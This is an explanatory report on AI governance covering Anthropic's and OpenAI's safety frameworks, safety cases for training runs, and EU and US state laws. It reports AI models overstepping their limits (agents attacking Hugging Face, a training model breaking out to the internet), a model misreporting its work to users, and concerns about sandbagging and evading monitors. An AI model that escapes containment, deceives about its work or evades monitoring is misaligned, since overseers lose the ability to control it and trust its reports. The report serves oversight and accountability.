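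The threshold also changed. The February survey had asked about replacing one junior researcher, but the threshold in force from 2 April concerned replacing the entire research staff or doubling the pace of progress. "The model cannot replace all our researchers" is a much weaker claim than "the model cannot replace a junior researcher", so Anthropic can keep making it for longer as its models improve. The part about pace at least covers the acceleration that METR said the February argument had missed. But in July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) made that part harder to meet by also requiring double the fastest pace Anthropic had seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI.

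Judging by thezvi's commentary in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the August Risk Report answers several of METR's objections. Anthropic discussed acceleration directly and looked for signs of it in other fields, including robotics, biotechnology, energy and weapons development. Some of this evidence is thin. For example, the estimate that AI had sped up robotics research by 10% came from one interview.

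Anthropic also used a new test, CoBench, which measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. The company left out problems that Mythos Preview could reliably diagnose, and estimated that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. Its unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview. A test with a threshold set in advance is better evidence than a survey whose lowest answer option is "under 50%". But in February a model had crossed such a threshold and Anthropic had relied on a survey instead, so a board should ask now what the company will do when a model reaches 85%.

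According to thezvi, by August many engineers were saying that Anthropic might be able to fully replace junior employees within several months. If they are right, the first step of the February argument will soon fail, and Anthropic will need a different argument for its newer models. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic also wrote that it was "less confident in this assessment" than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

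Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "low" in August. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) described the rating as unchanged. That is correct relative to the "low" in Anthropic's February argument, but the August rating was higher than the "very low" in the February summary.

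## OpenAI's framework and its safety cases for training runs

Anthropic's Risk Reports are mostly about models it has already trained. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that a developer should also have to justify continuing to train a model, because a model can do damage before anyone decides to release it. That July, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test.

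Until then, OpenAI's main safety rules, set out in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), had dealt mostly with release. The second version of the framework dates from 15 April 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI admitted that these rules were outdated and said it was rewriting them, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It is unclear whether the new version has appeared, so the April 2025 text is still the best guide to how OpenAI organises its evidence.

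### What OpenAI tracks

OpenAI calls a harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars. This financial threshold is over a hundred times the $1 billion that Barrett and colleagues used for Google DeepMind's safety case. A cyberattack costing $50 billion would fall below it, although OpenAI says its other safeguards also deal with smaller harms.

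OpenAI tracks a dangerous capability most closely if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, impossible with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas meet all five conditions, and each has two capability thresholds.

| Tracked category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | The model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process of making a threat without human help. |
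| Cybersecurity | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal. |
| AI self-improvement | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. | The model fully automates AI research. |

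A model at the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical threshold also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Version 2 contains no safeguards for the Critical level, but OpenAI committed to halting development of such a model until the company had specified them.

One sign of Critical self-improvement is that OpenAI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. In OpenAI's example, a generation then takes four weeks. If the company waited three months to confirm the pace, it would build about three more generations in the meantime. OpenAI acknowledges that this is a lagging indicator and pairs it with an earlier one, a "superhuman research-scientist agent". Anthropic's threshold is lower, at double the normal pace of progress, though the two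 companies measure pace differently.

OpenAI tracks only risks that can be measured, so several risks that matter for misalignment have no High or Critical threshold. It puts these in "research categories", which include sandbagging, acting for long periods without human direction, and undermining safeguards by deception or sabotage. These can still affect a decision. If a model that has reached a threshold in a tracked category can also undermine safeguards, the argument for its safeguards has to hold up despite that ability.

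### One decision, from the tests to the board

Imagine that OpenAI wants to release a model that is unusually good at biology. Under version 2, the decision would go through these steps.

1. The technical team runs automated tests on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, since a determined attacker might get past the refusals. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical. This model scores above the one for High.
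2. The team puts the results in a Capabilities Report and sends it to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide that the model has reached High or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts. It asks for a deep dive, which confirms that novices would get real help.
3. The team writes a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the release could lead to severe harm, matches each with safeguards, gives evidence of how well they work, and assesses the residual risk.
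4. The Safety Advisory Group can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and suggest alternatives. It recommends giving access only to biologists whose identity OpenAI has checked.
5. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision and accepts the residual risk.
6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand reports. The board can reverse it.

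The Safety Advisory Group only advises. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who has the final say within the group. Leadership can also decide without the group, which in OpenAI's words "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". In the example, the chief executive could open the model to everyone, and under the framework, that would still be a properly made decision.

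The board can overrule him, but its approval isn't required, and OpenAI does not promise that the committee will see a decision before release. Directors can therefore object only if they learn of a doubtful decision in time. OpenAI keeps a record of the group's decisions and reasons, so an internal auditor could list every case in which leadership didn't follow the advice and check when the committee found out.

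### What counts as sufficient

OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but gives no figure for the risk that may remain. The Safety Advisory Group considers how capable the model is, how it could cause harm, how well the safeguards work, and how much risk already comes from other companies' models.

The requirement is more precise for individual safeguards. The team has to choose how to measure each one's effectiveness and what level it must reach. For example, testers might pose as criminals and count how many of them the monitoring catches. OpenAI used to rerun its capability tests on the model with the safeguards switched on, an approach it now calls flawed. A model that refuses every question on a biology test will get a low score, but it might still answer someone who spent a week looking for a way around the refusals.

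The Safeguards Report is the closest thing to a safety case in the framework. To address misuse, OpenAI suggests a team could claim that malicious users cannot get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will stop them in time, or that the people with access are trustworthy. To address misalignment, a team could claim that the model cannot act alone, that it has good values, that it follows instructions, that people and other AI systems will catch it if it misbehaves, or that its permissions are too limited for it to do harm. Most of these claims correspond to the inability, control and trustworthiness arguments that Clymer and colleagues described.

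To show that the safeguards are sufficient, the team has to cover "all plausible known" routes to severe harm, each with at least one of these claims. This leaves out routes that nobody has thought of and routes wrongly judged implausible. Google DeepMind's first premise had the same weakness, and Barrett and colleagues found routes that the safety case had missed.

If a competitor releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but only if overall risk does not meaningfully increase, it announces the change, and its safeguards stay stronger than the competitor's. These are good conditions, but the framework doesn't apply them when the Safety Advisory Group makes its ordinary judgement of whether safeguards are sufficient, which also takes competitors' models into account. A reviewer should look for any recommendation that relies on what competitors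 have done and was made without a public announcement.

### When a model approached Critical

In April 2025, OpenAI had no models at the Critical threshold and expected to update the framework before one reached it. By August 2026, it had preliminary evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the threshold for cybersecurity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI had paused training on its latest models for two weeks to strengthen its research systems. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, until it had "more evidence of alignment" from smaller runs.

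Holding back the largest run was sensible, because bad behaviour is cheaper and safer to discover in small runs. But "more evidence" only becomes a decision criterion once someone has written down how much is needed and of what kind. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. A director should ask what standard OpenAI applied to the model's cyber abilities and when it was written. If OpenAI wrote the standard after testing the model, the company could have fitted it to what the model's safeguards already achieved.

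### The September guidelines

On 20 September, a model in training exploited a gap in OpenAI's network controls and reached the internet. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

Eight days after the incident, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a grader, often another program, rewards high-scoring attempts. The model can learn to cheat if cheating scores well, and it may be using real tools while it learns.

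OpenAI would like this documentation to amount to a safety case, but calls that an "aspirational north star". It doubts that safety cases for AI can soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody predicted. Aviation safety cases have not always been rigorous either, as the Nimrod's showed.

The guidelines have three parts: technical safeguards, operational guidelines and investigations of misalignment incidents.

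The technical part covers training, containment and monitoring. People and AI agents should check the training tasks for flaws that reward cheating. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should track whether a model recognises tests and set thresholds for blocking a run. Graders should not see the model's chain of thought, because a model penalised for what it writes there might learn to hide its plans. For containment, OpenAI recommends putting several layers of security around the sandbox (the closed computing environment in which a model runs) and constantly trying to break through them. It also recommends storing records of what agents do so that nobody, including an agent, can alter them.

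Monitoring should have high recall, meaning that it catches nearly all misbehaviour of the kinds OpenAI already knows about. High recall usually brings more false alarms, and staff who see many of them may become slow to respond. This is one reason the affected training run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a serious alert within a set time.

In August, OpenAI had described a procedure that depended more on people. Its monitoring system was meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff then had another 30 minutes to confirm that it was a false alarm, and were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't. The activity might therefore continue for an hour after detection even if everyone followed the procedure. IT之家 reported that by November OpenAI had a "Control Room" that could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. Nearly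 all the delay would then come from noticing the problem and deciding what to do.

The automatic pause stops the run if nobody answers an alert, but it doesn't help if an engineer acknowledges the alert, misjudges it and lets the run continue. An auditor should therefore ask what acknowledging an alert involves, and how many of the acknowledged alerts later turned out to be real.

### Who can stop a training run

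The operational part covers who writes and approves the safety case. The fullest account is 卜淑情's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site. Once the safety case is finished, another team member looks for flaws in the argument, assesses the risk independently, and writes a dissent. The training team has to reply.

Giving one person the task of finding faults partly answers Leveson's objection about confirmation bias. It is cheaper than the outside "risk case" that Clymer and colleagues proposed, and someone close to the run may understand it better than an outsider. But that person still has to work with the people they criticise. The dissent will be more useful if the senior reviewers and the board receive it in full, with the training team's reply.

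The safety case then goes to several senior leaders. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* lists a research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run, so those who want to continue have to persuade them all. Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group can only recommend, but here the head of safety can stop a run without persuading anyone else.

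The senior leader in charge of a run is also personally accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI wants performance reviews to reflect this. That leader may be a research lead or vice-president, in which case one of the vetoes belongs to the person who probably most wants the run to continue, and the other two reviewers have more distance from it. Accountability gives the leader a reason to prevent incidents but also a reason to describe them as minor, so someone else should decide how serious an incident was.

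It is also unclear how the vetoes fit with the chief executive's power under the framework to make all final decisions about deployment. OpenAI should state in writing, before the first disagreement, whether he could overrule the head of safety on a training run. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi also proposes vetoes for the board and for members of the technical staff, so that the power to stop a run is not concentrated at one level of management.

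The Safety and Security Committee can see the safety case, and auditors should get enough access to check whether its contents are true. OpenAI should also have a plan ready to pause every affected run at once if someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw. Barrett and colleagues had wanted a similar condition in Google DeepMind's safety case, which had only a time limit.

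### After an incident

The last part of the guidelines covers investigations, in which researchers should look for the cause of serious misbehaviour by experiment. They can remove one ingredient of the training to see whether the behaviour disappears (ablation), or run the model again from the same point to see how often it does the same thing (resampling). They should also be able to trace where the model's output went, because a misaligned model may have produced training data for other models or graded their work, as IT之家 notes.

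During an investigation, employees would get regular updates and could apply to see the original records. OpenAI would tell affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish the findings afterwards.

thezvi objects that the guidelines don't count an attempt as an incident if a safeguard stopped it or the model gave up. He has a point, since a blocked attempt is evidence about what the model is inclined to do. It is also the kind of evidence that a safety case relying on good containment might otherwise hide. He thinks that even following every guideline would not add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, but that it would be far better than current practice.

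OpenAI published the recommendations while it was still putting them into effect, so they describe its intentions. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, has since quit the company. According to The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he wrote in *The Atlantic* on 3 October that OpenAI moved from launch to launch too quickly to take enough care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its practices. If Robinson is right, a required dissent could become paperwork completed to meet a deadline, as the Nimrod's safety case did.

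### The stages that the guidelines leave out

The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning. As The Indian Express pointed out, they do not cover a model's use inside OpenAI or its release to the public. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, which is not strictly a training run, though better sandboxes and records would help there too. Covering only one stage leaves the kind of gap that Feakins and colleagues had warned about. For example, a training team might assume that a model will never have internet access, and an internal team might then connect it.

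OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model advances to the next stage. During research, when OpenAI knows least about how a model will behave, it relies mainly on containment and monitoring. Models train without live internet access, and OpenAI has its strongest models try to break out of the system. During internal deployment, a model may have access to the wider internet, the company's code and staff messages, so OpenAI has to rely more on the model's alignment and on monitoring.

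The evidence for one stage is therefore not enough for the next. A model's record of never escaping from a sandbox supports a control argument about the sandbox, but it gives little reason to trust the model with an employee's permissions. A safety review that used the record to justify those permissions would contain an undercutting defeater.

The three documents also give different people the power to say no.

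| | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Guidelines, September 2026 | Staged reviews, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Mainly release | Whether a reinforcement learning run starts or continues | Whether a model moves to the next stage |
| Main evidence | Capabilities and Safeguards Reports | Safety case and written dissent | Evaluations of the model and its safeguards |
| Who can stop it | Chief executive or delegate; the board can reverse the decision | Any one of the senior reviewers | The Safety Advisory Group may review the decision, and the Safety and Security Committee may oversee it |

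The word "may" in the last column comes from OpenAI, which wrote in November that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. Under the framework, the group reviews every release within its scope. The difference could be loose wording in a blog post, or it could mean that some reviews never reach the group. A director could find out by asking for a list of the models that advanced a stage since July and who approved each one.

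OpenAI also described safety cases as an aspiration in September, but by November it listed them among the "new processes" it had introduced. Both descriptions may be true if OpenAI now writes such documents but does not yet consider them rigorous enough. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that the company has since described outside assessors' work as "complementing our safety cases".

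### GPT-6.1 Astra

On the day it published the guidelines, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, its next planned model. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal*, in an interview quoted by thezvi, that the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also did worse than GPT-6 Astra on "scope authorization", meaning that it went ahead without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

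This is the clearest public example of an OpenAI safety test changing a release decision. Neither fault is a tracked category with a High or Critical threshold, but they contradict two claims suggested in the framework for a Safeguards Report, that a model has good values and that it follows instructions. OpenAI may have based its decision on those contradictions, or it may have used a separate set of release tests.

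OpenAI's explanations for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra differ in emphasis. Sam Altman, the chief executive, described the decision as a normal business one, because the model would not have been good for users. In November, OpenAI said it had held the model back because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. The explanations are compatible, since a model that lies about its work is both a poor product and a safety problem. But they would lead to different decisions about an equally deceptive model that users loved.

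The published accounts don't include the test scores, the size of the decline or the score that would have been acceptable. It is also unclear from them whether OpenAI had written the criterion in advance, who made the decision, and whether the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee took part. Without these facts, an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI applied an existing rule or made a good judgement at the time.

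If the rule was that a new model must not be worse than the last one, the result depends on how safe the last model was. A model slightly less deceptive than a very deceptive predecessor would pass, so a board should also ask for a fixed limit.

OpenAI hopes to put the same base model through more reinforcement learning and build future models from it. That is reasonable, but a pass is less convincing after repeated attempts. Suppose a model that is still too deceptive has a 10% chance of passing the tests by luck. If OpenAI trained five such candidates and the results were independent, there would be a 41% chance that at least one passed (1 − 0.9⁵). A safety case for the successor should report how many candidates failed before it and include some tests the training team did not use while fixing the problem.

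### A proposal for shared thresholds

OpenAI says these delays are costly when it doesn't know whether competitors follow similar standards. On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed common rules in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for limits, which can change over time, on how far AI surpasses people. They also said developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards at each of a series of capability thresholds before going further.

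They would base the thresholds on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the N words that actually come next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

For example, if a model gives four successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity.

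Perplexity has an advantage over the tests that Opus 4.6 outgrew, because a developer can measure it throughout training without having to keep inventing harder questions. But it doesn't directly measure danger. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has acknowledged that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch. So a company could make a model much more capable by training it to reason for longer, without crossing a perplexity threshold.

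Altman and Brockman want the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability, or how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes and unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. They do not state how a developer would pass, and they don't specify a test, an assessor or any numbers. A complete criterion, with numbers invented here for illustration, might be that nobody trains a model below a perplexity of 4 on an agreed text until an outside assessor has staged 1,000 violations and the monitor has caught at least 990.

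In an essay of 22 November, Pachocki had called on developers to agree on the monitoring improvements needed before each threshold. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) describes the essay as the basis of the proposal. Developers therefore still have to negotiate the criteria, and InfoCom notes that OpenAI also left open who would enforce them and what role governments would have. To help establish a shared measure, OpenAI has published the perplexity of its models over time. It calculated the figures with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

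## What laws and the White House Accord require

A legal duty is harder for a developer to drop than a voluntary promise, such as the one Anthropic dropped when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. The European Union and California already require developers to write some of these safety documents, and New York and Illinois will do so from January 2027.

The state laws mostly require developers to disclose what they do. Only the European rules require a developer to explain in writing why the remaining risk is acceptable, which is the main purpose of a safety case.

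| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer writes | A framework, and a Model Report for each model | A framework, a transparency report for each new model, and regular summaries about internal use | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California, plus a yearly outside audit |
| How it justifies accepting the risk | A written justification, with conditions that would end it | It describes its thresholds and safeguards and summarises its risk assessments | As in California | As in California; an auditor checks that it followed its framework |
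| Who receives it | The EU's AI Office; the public may get summaries | The public; the state's emergency office gets the internal-use summaries | The public; a new state office evaluates developers | The public; the state's emergency agency gets the internal-use summaries |
| What it may withhold | Sensitive details, from the public summaries | Trade secrets and details that affect security or public safety | Follows California's template | Follows California's template |
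| Penalty for a false or missing statement | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Civil penalties, with a separate limit for repeat violations |

### The European Model Report

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, and extra duties on those whose models could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes a model belongs in the second group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains how to meet the extra duties.

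Developers don't have to follow the Code and may show in some other way that they comply with the Act (*Overview of the Code of Practice*, EU Artificial Intelligence Act website, 2025). Either way, since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, get access to a model or have it recalled.

A developer that signs the Code writes a Safety and Security Framework, which is its standing policy, and then a Safety and Security Model Report for each model. The Model Report describes the model, the risks the developer assessed, the safeguards and the reasons for going ahead. The developer sends it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

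METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which developers can adapt, shows how a company might reach and defend that decision.

1. The company identifies the risks. It always includes cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and adds any others that the model's abilities suggest.
2. For each risk, it defines tiers of dangerous ability, including at least one that its models have not reached. It also lists the safeguards each tier needs.
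3. It tests the model, compares the results with the tiers and leaves a safety margin for uncertainty.
4. It decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. If not, it adds safeguards and assesses the risk again.

The developer chooses the tiers. In the sample, one tier for cyberattacks starts where a model succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. The Code does not prescribe any figure, so two companies could assess equally dangerous models and disagree about whether the risk is acceptable.

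METR does not believe its own sample framework reduces risks to acceptable levels. A company could copy it, fill in the blanks and have a framework that addresses the law's headings but leaves too much risk. A regulator reading such a framework has to ask why the company set each threshold where it did.

The European duties start before release. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life begins with its large pretraining run, and the developer must keep assessing the risk from then on. METR's sample therefore schedules light tests each time the effective computing power doubles, after each later phase of training, and before the model gets new tools or new users inside the company. A full assessment is due before the model goes on the market and whenever something relevant changes.

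For its most capable models, the developer also repeats the full assessment every six months. It may skip this if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable one is due within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. Under the last exception, any mistake in the older assessment carries over to the new judgment.

The fines are large enough for a board to notice. A company with worldwide turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €300 million for breaking the Act's rules on general-purpose models or giving the Commission misleading information.

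### California's framework and transparency report

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, and places its heaviest duties on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control.

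A large developer has to publish a framework and follow it. The framework describes how the company approaches ten topics, including:

- the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk
- the safeguards it applies when a model reaches them
- how it reviews the assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
- its use of outside assessors
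- the risk that a model used internally gets around the company's oversight.

The law does not set a standard for any of these. A company that rarely hires outside assessors could apparently comply by describing its approach accurately. Companies must also say how they review their safeguards before a release, but they need not publish an argument that the safeguards are good enough.

A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. A large developer's report summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside assessors. A system card counts if it contains the same information. The duty applies only when the developer makes the model available to others, so a company that keeps a model to itself, as Anthropic plans to do with Model 2, need not publish a report.

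For internal use, the company instead sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its risk assessments every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that it chooses. These summaries are exempt from public-records requests, so outsiders may learn very little about a powerful model that the company uses only internally.

Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can. They must also keep the unredacted text for five years, which lets an investigator compare the removed material with the reason given for removing it.

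The law forbids developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it. It also forbids large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt.

Anthropic's staff survey shows how hard that line might be to draw. The Risk Report and the system card described its answers differently. Anthropic could argue that it made an honest mistake and that METR still accepted the conclusion. But publishing two different accounts of the same evidence makes it easier for a prosecutor to argue that one is misleading.

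Only the state attorney general can sue a large developer for these penalties. The same $1 million maximum applies to a company that breaks its own framework, which gives companies a reason to write vague commitments. "We will test every model for weapons knowledge before release" is easier to break, and easier to check, than "We will carry out appropriate testing." The law limits this a little by requiring a company to publish any material change to its framework within 30 days, with a justification, so readers can at least see when a clear promise is replaced with a vague one.

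The law also requires large developers to let employees who work on these risks report dangers or violations anonymously inside the company. Officers and directors must see those reports at least once a quarter, except any that accuse them personally. A board can therefore compare what management tells it about a model with what staff have reported.

### New York and Illinois

New York's amended law follows California's approach. The original act set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the amendment cut both by nine-tenths, to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amended law also uses California's revenue threshold. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) lists 1 January 2027 as the effective date.

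New York will also have an office in its Department of Financial Services to evaluate large developers. California's emergency office has no similar general duty to evaluate them. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* explains that the attorney general can sue over false statements or missing reports, but that private citizens cannot sue under the act. The act also provides for rulemaking, so officials may later require more detail than the statute does.

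Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring audits. The governor signed the law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It takes effect in January 2027 and the audits start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). In most other respects, the law closely follows the definitions and structure of the other two state laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

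Illinois allows 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency agency and attorney general, compared with 15 days in California, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Both states shorten the limit to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audits as a move from transparency to verification. The law firm Akerman says the auditor determines whether the developer is following its own stated protocols, which is narrower than "verification" may suggest.

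If a framework requires a test of weapons knowledge before every release, the auditor can ask for the results and confirm that the company ran the test on the right version of the model. These checks don't show whether the test would have revealed a dangerous ability, so a company could pass the audit with a useless test. Haddon-Cave criticized audits of this kind.

Compliance audits can still find serious problems, such as the gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers, if the company's framework promises the safeguard that failed. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists rules on auditors' access and on the reporting, retention and publication of their results, so a company can't just give auditors a few documents and keep their findings private.

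### One framework for California and Europe

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the framework it publishes under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework it maintains under the European Code. OpenAI uses the European term "systemic risk" to include California's "catastrophic risk", and its European Model Report also serves as the Californian transparency report. Using one document for both regulators makes it less likely that they receive different accounts of the same safeguards.

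OpenAI's two frameworks define severe risk differently. The Frontier Governance Framework includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the Preparedness Framework counts only far larger harms as severe. A director who reads that a model poses no "severe" risk needs to know which definition the author used.

The Frontier Governance Framework has three tiers each for cyberattacks, for weapons and for loss of control. In the first two areas, the upper tiers largely repeat the High and Critical thresholds of the Preparedness Framework. Loss of control gets its own scale:

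- Tier 1: the model can do complex tasks, shows basic situational awareness when prompted and deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted tests.
- Tier 2: it works about as well as a human expert and can reliably avoid detection, including by people who monitor its chain of thought.
- Tier 3: it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control.

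OpenAI calls most of this scale exploratory. Sandbagging is a particular problem because a model that can evade monitoring may also hide that ability during the tests that assign it a tier.

OpenAI has no tiers yet for harmful manipulation. It thinks monitoring after release may deal with this risk better than tests beforehand. That may be right for influence operations, for example, which depend on how people use the model. But the company still has to decide before release whether the risk is acceptable, and a regulator could fairly ask what finding would make it unacceptable.

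OpenAI weighs the scale and probability of harm against the safeguards and adds a safety margin. It treats the abilities found in one round of tests as a minimum, because better prompts and software may reveal more. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. OpenAI won't deploy a model without further safeguards if the residual risk is too high, but the framework gives no figure for "too high".

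OpenAI also documents why it considers the risk acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer apply. A useful condition would be specific, such as "this conclusion no longer holds if the model gets internet access".

The promises about involving outsiders are weaker. OpenAI "may" ask external experts for input, while METR's sample commits a developer to give independent evaluators access to its most capable model versions, with an exception for models that are similarly safe or safer.

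OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance in California, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible in the EU, where its directors oversee the risk. If executives in San Francisco decide on a release, those directors need the Model Report early enough to object and need to know whether they can stop the release in Europe.

### Reporting on models used inside the company

Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Their guide, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes one standard for internal-use reports that would satisfy SB 53, the RAISE Act and the European Code.

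A report every three months could easily miss such a period. Six weeks of internal use starting at a random point in a 13-week quarter have about a 54% chance (7/13) of ending before the next report is due. Maheshwari and colleagues therefore want a new report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The report should describe the safeguards and the residual risk and argue why the model is safe to use in this way, which makes it a short safety case for internal deployment.

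The guide organises the evidence around three risk factors and two "threat vectors" (sources of harm), one of which is an insider, and recommends indicators for each of the six combinations. Most indicators can appear in a public summary, but those about insiders mainly belong in a confidential submission because they might show a dishonest employee the company's weaknesses.

According to Maheshwari and colleagues, all three factors together with at least one source of harm can lead to a harmful outcome. This does not establish that harm requires all three factors, so a company cannot conclude from this claim alone that harm is ruled out when one is missing.

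For an invented coding assistant, a report might contain:

- Use: 400 engineers have used the model since 3 March to write and test code. It cannot change live systems unless a person approves.
- Ability: in tests, it got past the company's monitor in 2 of 200 attempts.
- Behaviour: staff found nine cases in which it exceeded its permissions, and the report describes each one.
- Safeguards: the monitor covers 97% of the model's actions, and on-call staff can shut it down within five minutes.
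- Insiders: 12 people can run the model without monitoring. Only the regulator sees this line.
- Residual risk: the head of security accepts the risk from the unmonitored 3% until 30 June, and explains why.
- Expiry: the conclusion ends if the model gets new tools or if another team starts using it.

A reader can question each line, for example by asking whether the 3% is a random sample of harmless actions or consists entirely of the most sensitive projects. A reader would not know to ask this if the report only described the monitoring as "extensive".

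### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The National Law Review describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and after release. The accord specifically mentions cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems.
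2. An internal team determines whether those controls work and whether the company is fixing the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
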